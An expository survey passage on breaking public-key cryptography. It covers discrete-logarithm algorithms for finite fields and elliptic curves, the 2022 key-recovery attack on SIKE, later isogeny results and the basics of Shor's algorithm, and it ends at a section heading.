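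In prime fields, this attack has advanced slowly. In 2016, Kleinjung, Diem and colleagues set a record with a 768-bit prime p, described in *Computation of a 768-bit prime field discrete logarithm*. They derived p from the digits of π so that nobody could suspect them of choosing an easy prime, and made sure that (p − 1)/2 was also prime, which rules out the shortcut that works when p − 1 has only small factors. In 2020 another team computed logarithms modulo a 240-digit prime, about 795 bits, and Thomé (2024) reported in *Large-scale computational records for public-key cryptography* that this record still stood.

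### Many servers with the same prime

Most of the work in index calculus depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it once and reuse it against everyone who shares that prime. Logjam, published in May 2015, is an attack on Diffie–Hellman in TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. US export rules of the 1990s had limited exported software to 512-bit primes, and many servers still supported primes of that size. A flaw in TLS let an attacker on the network trick a browser and a server into using one.

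The team found that 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime. After about a week of preparation for a prime of that size, they could compute any single logarithm in about a minute. They estimated that a state could do the same for the 1,024-bit primes then in wide use, and recommended at least 2,048 bits. The downgrade was a fault in the protocol. The speed of computing logarithms was a real loss of security, but larger keys can repair it, and the assumption that discrete logarithms are hard for large primes remained intact.

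Sharing a group helps attackers who use generic algorithms, too. In a group with N elements, about N^(2/3) steps of preparation let an attacker compute each later logarithm in about N^(1/3) steps. For a 256-bit group, the preparation alone would take about 2^171 steps.

### The collapse in small characteristic

The elements of a finite field of size 2^n or 3^n can be written as polynomials with coefficients modulo 2 or 3. That prime is the field's characteristic, and fields of small characteristic were popular because hardware handles them efficiently. Polynomials factor, as whole numbers do, so index calculus works here too, with polynomials of low degree in place of small primes. For decades the best algorithms took time L(1/3), about the same as in prime fields. Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel (2016), in *Indiscreet logarithms in finite fields of small characteristic*, describe progress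 as essentially static for nearly thirty years. Then, within a few months in 2013, new algorithms made the problem much easier.

Antoine Joux's algorithm, from February of that year, finds relations with almost no searching. In a field with q elements, the polynomial X^q − X is the product of the factors X − a, one for each element a. With coefficients modulo 3, for example, X³ − X = X(X − 1)(X − 2). Joux represents the large field by polynomials in an element x, chosen so that x^q equals a fraction h₀(x)/h₁(x), where h₀ and h₁ have degree about 2. Then x^q − x equals both a product of q polynomials of degree 1 and a fraction whose numerator, h₀ − x·h₁, has degree at most 3.

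A random polynomial of degree 3 splits into factors of degree 1 about one time in six. When the numerator splits this way, setting the two expressions equal gives a relation among the logarithms of h₁ and degree-1 polynomials. One side of the relation always factors, whereas older methods needed both sides to factor by chance. Replacing x by (ax + b)/(cx + d) yields about q³ further candidates. The coefficients come from a field with q² elements, so there are only about q² logarithms to find. If q is comparable to the degree of the large field's polynomials, this stage takes polynomial time.

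The remaining difficulty is to express a target of high degree in terms of polynomials of degree 1, a step called the descent. Joux's method for this brought the total running time to about L(1/4). In June 2013, *A quasi-polynomial algorithm for discrete logarithm in finite fields of small characteristic* (Barbulescu, Gaudry, Joux et al.) presented a better descent.

Suppose the target is a polynomial P of degree D. The attacker substitutes P for x in Joux's identity. One side becomes a product of shifted copies of P, each equal to P − μ for some constant μ. The other side has degree around 3D and a fair chance of splitting into factors of degree at most D/2. The attacker collects about q² such relations, one for each possible shifted copy, and solves the linear system to eliminate every copy except P itself. The logarithm of P is then a combination of the logarithms of roughly q²D polynomials,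 each of degree at most D/2.

The attacker repeats this for each new polynomial. If the original target has degree k, about log₂ k rounds reach degree 1, where the logarithms are already known. The descent involves about (q²k)^(log₂ k) polynomials. When q is at most comparable to k, the running time is n^(O(log n)) for an input of n bits, which is quasi-polynomial. For a field with 2^n elements, where q would be too small, the attacker first embeds the field in a somewhat larger one. The method gradually loses this advantage for larger q, and it does not help in prime fields, which have no polynomials of this kind.

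The analysis relied on three heuristic assumptions: that suitable h₀ and h₁ exist, that the polynomials in the descent split as often as random ones do, and that the linear systems contain enough independent equations. Other researchers soon described "traps", polynomials on which the descent gets stuck, though an attacker can work around them. A second quasi-polynomial algorithm, by Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel, needed only a suitable representation of the field. Kleinjung and Wesolowski (2019), in *Discrete logarithms in quasi-polynomial time in finite fields of fixed characteristic*, removed that condition too and proved an expected running time of (pn)^(2 log₂ n + O(1)) for the field with p^n elements. Lido (2022), in *A provably quasi-polynomial algorithm for the discrete logarithm problem in finite fields*, gave another proven algorithm, which partly follows the one from 2013. By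 contrast, nobody has proved that any discrete logarithm problem used in cryptography is hard.

These theorems are a poor guide to running times in practice. With p = 2 and n = 1,000, the formula of Kleinjung and Wesolowski gives about 2^219 even without the O(1) term. The record computations combine the relations that take almost no work to find with several kinds of descent, each used at the degrees where it is fastest. In February 2013 Joux computed logarithms in a field with 2^1,778 elements, and by May he had reached 2^6,168. Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel reached 2^9,234 in January 2014. In 2019 they and two colleagues reached 2^30,750 using about 2,900 core-years (years of work on one processor core). The 795-bit prime-field record took a similar amount of work, about 3,100 core-years, though the binary field had nearly 39 times as many bits.

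### Curves that lead back to finite fields

An elliptic curve group usually consists of the points (x, y) that satisfy an equation y² = x³ + ax + b over a finite field, plus one extra point that acts as zero. To add two points, one draws the line through them, finds where it meets the curve again and reflects that point. The discrete logarithm problem is to find n given a point P and its multiple nP. Points don't factor as numbers and polynomials do, so there is no obvious way to apply index calculus. This was the main attraction of these groups when Victor Miller and Neal Koblitz proposed them for cryptography in 1985.

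In 1991 Alfred Menezes, Tatsuaki Okamoto and Scott Vanstone showed that some curves are much weaker than others. They used a pairing, a function e that takes two points and returns an element of a finite field. Because e(xP, Q) = e(P, Q)^x, a pairing turns a logarithm on the curve into a logarithm in the field, where index calculus works. If the curve is defined over a field with q elements, the pairing's values lie in a field with q^k elements, where k is the curve's embedding degree. For almost all curves, k is so large that writing down an element of this larger field is infeasible. For supersingular curves, k is at most 6. A supersingular curve over a 256-bit prime field has k = 2, so the pairing moves its logarithms to a 512-bit field, where index calculus is practical.

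Around the year 2000, cryptographers began using pairings to build three-party key exchange, short signatures, and identity-based encryption, in which an email address can serve as a public key. These schemes need an embedding degree small enough to compute the pairing but large enough to make logarithms hard in the field it maps into. Supersingular curves in characteristic 2 and 3, with embedding degrees of 4 and 6, seemed ideal because they were fast. The attacks of 2013 broke discrete logarithms in the fields that the pairings on these curves map into.

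One popular curve led to a field with 2^(4 × 1,223) elements, and designers had estimated its security at 128 bits. In 2014 Granger, Kleinjung and Zumbrägel lowered the estimate to 59 bits. They also computed a discrete logarithm in a field with 2^(12 × 367) elements, which came from a related curve. By 2016 another team had computed one in the field with 3^(6 × 509) elements, which came from the leading choice of curve in characteristic 3. These results ended pairing-based cryptography on supersingular curves of characteristic 2 and 3, including the curves first proposed for Boneh, Lynn and Shacham's short signatures. Identity-based encryption and short signatures survived because designers could move them to other curves.

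Most designers moved to non-supersingular curves over prime fields, constructed to have embedding degree 12. With a 256-bit prime p, the pairing maps into a 3,072-bit field with p^12 elements, which designers again credited with about 128 bits of security. In 2016 Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a version of the number field sieve for fields with p^k elements where k is composite. It builds the field in two stages, which shrinks the numbers that must factor into small primes. Vaudenay had already exploited a degree with many divisors in his attack on the Chor–Rivest scheme. The new sieve's running time is still L(1/3), but with a smaller constant, and later estimates put the 256-bit curves at roughly 100 to 110 bits of security. Designers responded by using primes of about 380 to 460 bits.

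### Anomalous curves

An elliptic curve over a field with p elements, for a prime p, is anomalous if it has exactly p points. In the late 1990s Nigel Smart, Igor Semaev, and the team of Takakazu Satoh and Kiyomichi Araki independently found polynomial-time attacks on these curves. The attacks work even though anomalous curves resist the pairing attack and have a prime number of points, which makes Shoup's lower bound as high as possible for groups of their size.

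The idea is easier to see in a simpler group, the numbers that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 107, multiplied modulo 107² = 11,449. By the binomial theorem, (1 + 107)^x equals 1 + 107x plus terms divisible by 107², which vanish. So (1 + 107)^76 is 1 + 76 × 107 = 8,133, and subtracting 1 and dividing by 107 recovers 76. On an anomalous curve, the attacker computes with coordinates modulo p² instead of p. Multiplying the points by p then moves them into a group of this easy kind, where a single division gives x. This breaks anomalous curves completely, even with larger keys, but designers can easily avoid them by counting a curve's points.

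### Well-chosen curves over prime fields

Standard curves such as P-256, which uses a 256-bit prime p, pass both checks because their number of points differs from p and their embedding degree is very large. Researchers have still tried to develop an index calculus for them. Galbraith and Gaudry's *Recent progress on the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem* reviews the main approach, which uses summation polynomials. A summation polynomial is zero at a list of x-coordinates when some points with those x-coordinates add up to zero. To find a relation, the attacker looks for roots whose coordinates all belong to a small chosen set.

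If the curve is defined over an extension field, the attacker can take coordinates from a smaller field inside it, which turns one equation over the large field into several over the small one. Diem proved in *On the discrete logarithm problem in elliptic curves* (2010) that this leads to subexponential expected time for certain sequences of extension fields with q^n elements, in which n grows, but more slowly than log q. A prime field contains no smaller field. The attacker can still treat some coordinates as small, but this doesn't make the equations easier to solve, and experiments with this approach have succeeded only at sizes far below those in use. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) contrasts the long line of index-calculus algorithms for finite fields with the lack of a known general equivalent for elliptic curves. Shor's quantum algorithm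 would compute discrete logarithms in both settings in polynomial time.

Elliptic-curve records have grown slowly, as expected if no attack is faster than a square-root attack, for which every two extra bits double the work. Bos (2009), in *112-bit prime ECDLP solved*, announced a logarithm on a curve over a 112-bit prime field, computed on more than 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. The previous record, from 2002, was 109 bits. *Brace for impact* (2025) still gives about 112 bits as the classical record for curves over prime fields, with 113 bits for a special type of curve and about 117 for a curve in characteristic 2.

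Some larger reported numbers refer to an easier task. On secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses, researchers have found keys that they already knew were within a range of 2^129 values. Knowing the range reduces the search to about 2^65 steps, so these results show how much computation people can carry out but do not break a full key. For comparison, cryptography.consulting's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?* gives 2^56 steps for Pollard's method on the 112-bit curve, 2^128 on P-256 and 2^192 on P-384.

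### New claims at the end of 2026

In October 2026 several researchers claimed the first subexponential classical algorithms for discrete logarithms on general elliptic curves over prime fields. According to Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, Akshima, Eike Kiltz and colleagues in Bochum gave an expected running time of 2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4))) for a b-bit field. Their algorithm, which nobody had yet reviewed, builds on the claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It wouldn't contradict Shoup's theorem, which doesn't cover attacks that use the points' coordinates.

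With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent at b = 256 is about 152, worse than Pollard's 128. It falls below b/2 only when b exceeds 65,536. The real constants look much less favourable, because the running times proved in the refutations are an improvement only at astronomically large input sizes. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) shows this for a central algorithm in OpenAI's version.

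A deterministic version by Shuchang Liu, Bingsheng Zhang and Kui Ren followed in November and set off claims on social media that elliptic-curve signatures were broken. Kanno (菅野), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, worked through the algorithm for P-256 and found that one exhaustive search within it would take far more computation than Pollard's whole attack. He saw no reason to change the estimate of about 128 bits, though he did not rule out a faster way of doing the search.

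The events of December are harder to assess because nobody has published the mathematics. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that unspecified discoveries made with AI threatened encryption. Google and Mozilla then announced that their browsers would move away from certificates that use P-256, and Google said Chrome would show a full-page warning from 15 March. *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that slightly more than half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key. It also quotes the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who suspected a partial weakening of a larger family of curves but saw no sign of a practical break. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, a joint government statement said there was no immediate and widespread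 threat.

In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, Cook (2026) repeats an unconfirmed rumour that an N-bit curve offers N/3 bits of security instead of N/2. P-256 would then have about 85 bits, and Cook estimates that breaking one key would cost very roughly $100 million. Shoup's bound implies that an attack this fast would have to exploit how the points are written, and no published attack on such curves does so at real key sizes. The rumoured attack would weaken these curves without breaking them completely, because P-384 would still provide the 128 bits that users had expected from P-256.

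## How published side information broke SIKE

Shor's quantum algorithm would find logarithms on every elliptic curve, so choosing a better curve does not protect against it. In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed an elliptic-curve key exchange whose secret is a path from one curve to another rather than a logarithm. They called it supersingular isogeny Diffie–Hellman (SIDH), and it became the core of SIKE, a candidate in NIST's competition for encryption that resists quantum computers. In July 2022 two researchers broke SIKE on a single core of an ordinary processor. Their attack depends on extra points that both parties must publish, so it does not solve the general problem of finding a path between two curves.

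### Isogenies and secret walks

An isogeny is a map between two elliptic curves that preserves addition, so the image of P + Q is the sum of the images of P and Q. For example, the formula

(x, y) → (y²/x², y(1 − x²)/x²)

takes points on y² = x³ + x to points on y² = x³ − 4x. Modulo 11, it sends both (5, 3) and (9, 10) to (3, 9). Those two points differ by (0, 0), which the isogeny sends to zero. The points that an isogeny sends to zero form its kernel, and for the isogenies that matter here, the degree is the size of the kernel. This one has degree 2, because its kernel contains only (0, 0) and the zero point.

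Any finite group of points on a curve is the kernel of some isogeny, and standard formulas compute that isogeny from the group. The work grows with the degree, but computing an isogeny of degree 2^216 takes little time when it is done as a chain of 216 isogenies of degree 2.

SIDH uses supersingular curves over a field with p² elements. Pairings make these curves a poor choice for discrete logarithms, but this doesn't affect SIDH. There are about p/12 of them, counting curves that differ only by a change of coordinates as one. Each has three outgoing isogenies of degree 2 and four of degree 3, all leading to supersingular curves. In a graph with these curves as points and the isogenies of one degree as edges, a fairly short random walk can end almost anywhere, and the end point gives no obvious clue to the route.

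### The SIDH key exchange

The public parameters are a prime of the form p = 2^a · 3^b − 1, a starting curve E, and four points on it. Every point whose order divides 2^a is a combination of the first two points, P and Q, and every point whose order divides 3^b is a combination of the other two, R and S. A toy version might use p = 2^5 · 3^4 − 1 = 2,591, which gives 217 supersingular curves. The smallest version of SIKE had a = 216 and b = 137.

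1. Alice picks a secret number k and computes the isogeny α whose kernel consists of the multiples of P + kQ. In the toy version this is a walk of five steps of degree 2, and it ends at a curve A.
2. Bob picks a secret number m and uses R + mS in the same way. His isogeny β is a walk of four steps of degree 3, ending at a curve B.
3. Alice publishes A with the points α(R) and α(S). Bob publishes B with β(P) and β(Q).
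4. Alice computes β(P) + kβ(Q) and uses its multiples as the kernel for a second walk, starting from B. Bob does the same with α(R) + mα(S), starting from A.

Both walks end at the same curve, up to a change of coordinates, because each combines the two secret kernels. Alice and Bob take their key from the curve's j-invariant, a number that does not depend on the coordinates.

In ordinary Diffie–Hellman, Alice can apply her secret exponent directly to whatever Bob sends. In SIDH, her secret is a point P + kQ on the starting curve E, and she can't use it directly to compute an isogeny from Bob's curve B. She needs the point's image under Bob's secret isogeny β, but Bob can't reveal β and she can't reveal her point. Since β preserves addition, that image is β(P) + kβ(Q), so Bob can publish β(P) and β(Q) and let Alice combine them.

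An eavesdropper can combine them too, and so learn what β does to every point whose order divides 2^a. In the toy version there are 32² = 1,024 such points. Two different isogenies of degree d between the same curves can agree on at most 4d points, which is 324 for Bob's degree of 81. Since 1,024 is more than 324, the published points determine Bob's secret isogeny. This alone is not a flaw, since an RSA modulus also determines its two primes. SIDH was secure only if nobody could compute the isogeny from the points in feasible time.

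### Two problems with one name

Petit (2018) set out the two problems separately in a lecture for mathematicians, four years before the attack.

| | Plain isogeny problem | Torsion-point problem |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Two supersingular curves | The two curves, the degree of a secret isogeny between them, and the images of two basis points |
| Find | Any isogeny between them | The secret isogeny |
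| Schemes that need it to be hard | SQIsign, an early isogeny-based hash function | SIDH, SIKE |
| Best classical attack in June 2022 | About p^(1/2) steps | About p^(1/4) steps |
| After August 2022 | Unchanged | Polynomial time |

Torsion points are points of finite order, such as P and Q. A fast algorithm for the plain problem would also have broken SIDH, but an algorithm that breaks SIDH need not solve the plain problem. Evidence that the plain problem is hard was therefore necessary for trusting SIKE, but not sufficient.

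### Ten years of confidence and warnings

The best general attack on SIDH resembles the two-list method for subset sum. Bob has about √p possible walks. The attacker lists the curves half a walk away from E and from B, then looks for a curve in both lists. This takes about p^(1/4) steps, or 2^108 for SIKE's smallest prime. Quantum search lowers the estimate only to p^(1/6), and neither method uses the published points.

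SIKE was the most compact scheme in NIST's competition, though slower than many others, and it relied on different mathematics from most of its rivals. In *The Case for SIKE*, a talk for NIST on 9 June 2021, Costello (2021) defended the scheme on its tenth anniversary, arguing that the underlying problem had come to look harder for classical computers and that quantum computers seemed to offer little help. Microsoft, his employer, had offered $50,000 for solving a reduced version called $IKEp217. NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round on 5 July 2022.

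In 2016 Steven Galbraith, Christophe Petit, Barak Shani and Yan Bo Ti showed that an attacker could recover a reused SIDH key by sending altered versions of the extra points and observing whether the exchange still worked. SIKE countered this by making the receiver recompute the sender's steps, a standard safeguard against dishonest senders. This safeguard does not protect against an eavesdropper who only reads the unaltered points.

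*Faster Algorithms for Isogeny Problems using Torsion Point Images* (Petit, 2017) introduced passive attacks that use the extra points. Petit observed that the best earlier passive attacks had not used them. His attacks worked on variants of SIDH in which one party's isogeny has a much larger degree than the other's. Victoria de Quehen and six colleagues extended the method in 2021. The new attacks did not work on SIKE, because its degrees, 2^a and 3^b, were nearly equal.

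Kutas and Petit gave the plainest warning shortly before the break, in their survey *Torsion point attacks on SIDH like cryptosystems* (2022). They pointed out that the hardness of the plain isogeny problem was not enough to make SIDH or SIKE secure. Yet most of the cryptanalysis listed on SIKE's own website dealt only with that problem.

### How Castryck and Decru's attack works

On 30 July 2022, less than four weeks after NIST's decision, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, which shows how to find Bob's walk one step at a time. The general attack has to handle whole walks because a wrong first step looks the same as the right one, but Castryck and Decru found a test to distinguish them.

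In the toy version, Bob's isogeny has degree 81. The attacker guesses its first step, an isogeny of degree 3 from E to a curve E₁, and computes the images P₁ and Q₁ of P and Q. If the guess is right, an isogeny of degree 27 leads from E₁ to B and takes P₁ and Q₁ to the points Bob published.

The order of Alice's points, 32, exceeds 27 by 5, so the attacker needs an isogeny γ of degree 5 from E₁ to some curve C. In SIKE's first version, the starting curve E was y² = x³ + x, which has an unusual symmetry ι that takes (x, y) to (−x, iy), where i² = −1. Applying ι twice turns (x, y) into (x, −y), so ι acts as a square root of −1. The map that takes each point T to T + 2ι(T) therefore has degree 1² + 2² = 5. The attacker can use the guessed step from E to E₁ to carry this map over to E₁.

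**Glue.** The attacker now combines C and B into their product, a two-dimensional object whose points are pairs of one point on C and one on B. The attacker then computes an isogeny from this product in five small steps. Its kernel is generated by the pairs (γ(P₁), β(P)) and (γ(Q₁), β(Q)) and has 32² = 1,024 elements. The first step normally turns the product into a surface that belongs to a single, more complicated curve, y² = f(x) with f of degree 6, and no longer splits into two elliptic curves.

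**Test.** If the guess was right, the surface splits into two elliptic curves again at the last step. If it was wrong, this almost never happens. In *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, an overview for number theorists, Sutherland (2022) counts about p³/2,880 surfaces that do not split and about p²/288 that do, so a random surface splits with probability of about 10/p. A wrong guess would pass about once in 260 tries in the toy version, but about once in 2^430 with SIKE's smallest prime. The attacker can detect a split by checking whether one determinant is zero, without finding the two curves.

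The splitting follows from a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. A matrix with rows (r, s) and (−s, r), multiplied by its transpose, gives r² + s² times the identity matrix. Multiplying points by r is an isogeny of degree r², so when the matrix acts on pairs of points, r² + s² is the sum of two degrees. Kani's theorem replaces r and s with isogenies that need not be multiplications, which here have degrees 27 and 5. Together with two companion isogenies, they form a map from C × B to another product of two elliptic curves. Applying this map and then its reverse multiplies every point by 27 + 5 = 32, so the map's kernel consists of pairs of points whose order divides 32. Bob has published how his isogeny acts on these points, so the attacker can write down the kernel without knowing the isogeny itself.

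Once the attacker knows the first step, they repeat the process for the second, and so on. Sometimes the missing degree doesn't have the right form. For example, after two steps in the toy version, the missing degree is 32 − 9 = 23, which is not a sum of two squares. The attacker can then guess several steps at once, use points of a smaller order, or lengthen Bob's walk by an extra step. For SIKE's smallest version, the attack takes a few hundred tests instead of a search through 3^137 (about 2^217) walks.

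The table gives times on a single processor core. The number in each name is the length of the prime in bits. The faster times in the last column come from Castryck and Decru's 2023 Eurocrypt talk, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*.

| Version | Purpose | July 2022 | April 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $IKEp217 | Microsoft's challenge | about 6 min | 85 s |
| SIKEp434 | NIST level 1 | 62 min | 10 min |
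| SIKEp503 | NIST level 2 | 2 h 19 min | 20 min |
| SIKEp610 | NIST level 3 | 8 h 15 min | 55 min |
| SIKEp751 | NIST level 5 | 20 h 37 min | 3 h 15 min |

The original attack was a total break of SIKE, taking only 20 times longer against the strongest proposed version than against the weakest.

### Maino, Martindale and Robert

Jao confirmed the result on NIST's mailing list the same evening, in the thread *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, which the pseudonymous member Doge Protocol (2022) had started. The attack needed the symmetry ι of SIKE's starting curve, or at least a known path to a curve that has one. Jao mentioned a possible repair from Costello's 2021 defence, in which each user could generate a random starting curve and keep its endomorphism ring (the collection of all isogenies from the curve to itself) unknown to others. He warned that the attack might turn out not to depend on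 the starting curve in this way.

It did, within two weeks. In *Eurocrypt 2023*, Pope (2023), who helped implement one of the attacks, recounts that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale had independently found an attack that assumes nothing about the starting curve. It ran in subexponential time, because the attacker had to search for a missing degree with only small prime factors. They also noticed that one successful test is enough. The two-dimensional map contains Bob's isogeny as one of its parts, so an attacker who has computed the map can recover the whole walk.

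Damien Robert then removed the need for the search. Every positive whole number is a sum of four squares, for example 23 = 3² + 3² + 2² + 1². A matrix built from the four numbers being squared acts on four copies of any elliptic curve and supplies the missing degree without a special symmetry. The attacker then has to work on a product with eight dimensions instead of two, which is cumbersome, but Robert proved that the attack runs in polynomial time for every starting curve, whereas Castryck and Decru had relied on heuristic assumptions.

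Designers later tried to save the key exchange by changing what the parties reveal. The attacks need the degree of the secret isogeny and the exact images of the points. M-SIDH multiplies the images by a secret number, and MD-SIDH hides the degree. The attacks don't apply directly to either scheme, but both need much larger parameters.

### Could anyone have foreseen the break?

Dustin Moody, one of the mathematicians in charge of NIST's competition, said the attack was unexpected, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop*. Decru was extending SIDH's methods for another purpose when he thought that his approach might work as an attack. He and Castryck searched the literature, found Kani's theorem, and had the attack within one or two days.

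The theorem had been in print for 14 years when Jao and De Feo published SIDH. Kristin Lauter had helped develop isogeny-based cryptography and had also worked on abelian surfaces, the kind of two-dimensional object that the attack uses. She told the magazine, "So shame on me for not thinking about it". That she missed the connection despite knowing both subjects suggests it was hard to see. Martindale and Lorenz Panny had given a talk in 2019 called "How to not break SIDH", about approaches that failed. Jao found it very unexpected that moving to more complicated objects would settle a question about simpler ones.

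The weak point in SIDH was much easier to predict than the method or date of the attack. Sutherland remarked two days after the attack that the extra points had always been a concern, and each of the earlier attacks mentioned above had used them. A cautious user in 2021 could have known that SIKE needed a stronger assumption than the hardness of the plain isogeny problem, and that passive attacks on this stronger assumption went back only about four years. The decade of work on "the isogeny problem" was mostly evidence that the plain problem was hard, which was not enough to make SIKE secure.

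This resembles the knapsack case, where Merkle and Hellman's keys were broken even though subset sum stayed hard. But the weakness in the knapsack scheme was a special structure that its designers had hidden in the weights. In SIDH, the weakness was the information the parties published about their secret walks, which made a walk easy to find even if it was as random as the scheme allowed.

### What survived

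The attacks need images of points under a secret isogeny, and several isogeny schemes never publish any. One is CSIDH, a key exchange in which the order of the two walks doesn't matter, so Alice can repeat her walk from Bob's curve without needing point images from him. The same property also exposes CSIDH to subexponential quantum attacks.

Another isogeny scheme is SQIsign, a signature scheme with small keys and signatures. *Whatever Happened To Isogenies?* (2023) notes that it was the only isogeny scheme submitted to NIST's new call for signatures in 2023. The public key is a curve and the private key is its endomorphism ring. Someone who knows the endomorphism rings of two curves can quickly find an isogeny between them. To sign a message, the signer produces an isogeny from the public curve to another curve that depends on the message, which should be infeasible without the private key.

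Forging a key for SQIsign means computing an endomorphism ring. Herlédan Le Merdy and Wesolowski (2025), in *Unconditional foundations for supersingular isogeny-based cryptography*, proved that this is equivalent to the plain isogeny problem, so a fast algorithm for either would give a fast algorithm for the other. As with discrete logarithms in a fixed group, random instances of the plain problem are about as hard as the worst ones, because an attacker who can solve it for random curves can take a random walk from any given curve, solve the problem where the walk ends, and join the two paths.

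Designers have since adopted Kani's theorem as a tool. Before 2022, they usually represented an isogeny of high degree as a chain of small steps, which works only if the degree has no large prime factors. *Breaking SIKE* (2023), a lecture on the aftermath, describes an isogeny instead by its degree and the images of two basis points whose order is more than twice the square root of the degree. Anyone can then use the attack's method to compute the isogeny at any other point. The kind of data that exposed Bob's secret can therefore concisely describe an isogeny that is meant to be public. Later versions of SQIsign use this to sign much faster.

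### Faster attacks on the plain problem in 2026

For years the best attack on the plain isogeny problem was a random walk, which needs hardly any memory. Of the roughly p/12 supersingular curves, about √p have coefficients in the smaller field of p elements. A walk from any curve reaches one of these after about √p steps, and finding the rest of the path is then much easier.

*The Isogeny Problems* (Castryck, De Feo and colleagues), published in July 2026, lists the field's seven foremost unsolved problems, based on a survey of eleven experts. A week later one of them, Benjamin Wesolowski, submitted the first improvement in the exponent for the plain isogeny problem. His paper, *The supersingular isogeny problem in time and memory $p^{1/3+o(1)}$* (2026), lowers the running time from about p^(1/2) to p^(1/3), assuming that certain numbers have only small prime factors as often as random ones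 do.

His algorithm uses the fact that every curve has a conjugate, obtained by raising its coefficients to the power p. Raising a point's coordinates to the power p always maps one curve to the other. If the attacker finds a different map back, the two together form a loop, an endomorphism that is more than multiplication by a whole number. Known reductions turn a method for finding such loops into a method for solving the whole problem. Udovenko (2026), in *Solving the supersingular isogeny problem*, searches for the same kind of loop in time p^(2/5) without relying on unproved assumptions, but describes the result as purely theoretical.

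For a 256-bit prime, the exponents alone would imply a reduction from 2^128 steps to about 2^85. But they omit the o(1) term, which in Wesolowski's algorithm includes an overhead that grows faster than any polynomial in the length of p. The memory needed grows at the same rate as the time. Wesolowski left the effect on real parameters open. In August, Mamah (2026) estimated it in *Concrete Security Assessment of Isogeny-based Cryptography with the new Isogeny-Path algorithm*. He found that the new algorithm does not beat the old low-memory attack at any practical memory size he considered, even with trade-offs that use less memory and more time. Quantum search could remove most of the memory but would save little time. On present estimates, the attack is an asymptotic improvement that is useless at real sizes, although the algorithm is only months old and others may improve it.

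*HyperSolver* (Panny, Rueger and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, is a more modest result with a more immediate use. It speeds up the old random-walk attack and runs it on graphics processors. Preliminary experiments suggest that it can solve instances with a 100-bit prime p in under 100 GPU-hours. Because the running time grows in proportion to √p, a 256-bit instance would take about 2^78 times as long.

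## What quantum computers do to factoring and discrete logarithms

SIKE was a candidate to replace RSA and elliptic-curve systems because Shor's quantum algorithms for factoring and discrete logarithms would break both. Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can run these algorithms on real keys. But estimates of the required size have fallen about a thousandfold since 2012, and governments and large companies have set dates for abandoning both systems.

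### From factoring to a repeating sequence

Shor's algorithm factors N by finding the period of a sequence, which is the number of steps after which it repeats. The attacker picks a random number a that shares no factor with N, and the sequence consists of the remainders when 1, a, a², a³ and so on are divided by N. For N = 15 and a = 7, the sequence is 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13 and so on, so its period is 4.

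This means 7^4 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, so 15 divides 7^4 − 1 = 2,400. Because the period is even, this number splits into (7² − 1)(7² + 1) = 48 × 50. The number 15 divides the product but neither 48 nor 50, so one of 15's prime factors divides 48 and the other divides 50. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5.

Some choices of a fail. With a = 14, the remainders alternate between 1 and 14, so the period is 2 and the two factors are 13 and 15. Their greatest common divisors with 15 are 1 and 15, which are only the trivial divisors. An odd period also fails. At least half of all choices avoid both problems, as Gidney and Ekerå note in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019), so a few attempts are usually enough.

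An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period. For a 2,048-bit RSA key, the period usually has hundreds of digits, so listing the sequence until it repeats would take far too long.

### How the quantum Fourier transform finds the period

A quantum computer stores data in qubits. A register of n qubits can hold a superposition, a weighted combination of all 2^n possible values. An operation on the register acts on all of these values at once, but a measurement returns only one, at random. Computing 7^x mod 15 for every x in superposition and then measuring would be no better than trying a single random x. A useful algorithm has to make the unhelpful values cancel out before the measurement.

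For N = 15, a small version could work as follows:

1. Put a four-qubit register into an equal superposition of x = 0 to 15.
2. Compute 7^x mod 15 in a second register.
3. Measure the second register. If the result is 4, the first register now holds only the values of x that produce 4, which are 2, 6, 10 and 14.
4. Apply the quantum Fourier transform to the first register and measure it.

Without the transform, the last measurement would give one of 2, 6, 10 and 14. Another run would probably start from a different remainder and give a number from a different list, so the spacing of 4 would stay hidden. The transform removes the effect of the starting point. Each remaining x contributes an arrow to each possible output y, turned through xy/16 of a full circle. For y = 4, the arrows have made 1/2, 1½, 2½ and 3½ turns, so they point the same way and reinforce each other. For y = 1, they lie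 a quarter-turn apart and cancel. Only the outputs 0, 4, 8 and 12 remain, all equally likely.

An output of 4 gives the fraction 4/16 = 1/4, and 12 gives 3/4. Both have the period, 4, as their denominator. An output of 8 gives 1/2, which suggests a period of 2, but the attacker can reject this because 7² leaves a remainder of 4, not 1. An output of 0 gives no information. At real sizes, the first register has about twice as many qubits as N has bits, and the outputs only approximate the right fractions. The attacker recovers the exact fractions with continued fractions, a classical method that is also enough to break standard Merkle–Hellman keys.

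The Fourier transform takes little computation, and nearly all the work is in step 2. An ordinary computer can raise one number to a power modulo N in under a second, even when N has thousands of bits, but a quantum computer has to do this for a whole superposition and protect that superposition from noise.

### Discrete logarithms have a period too

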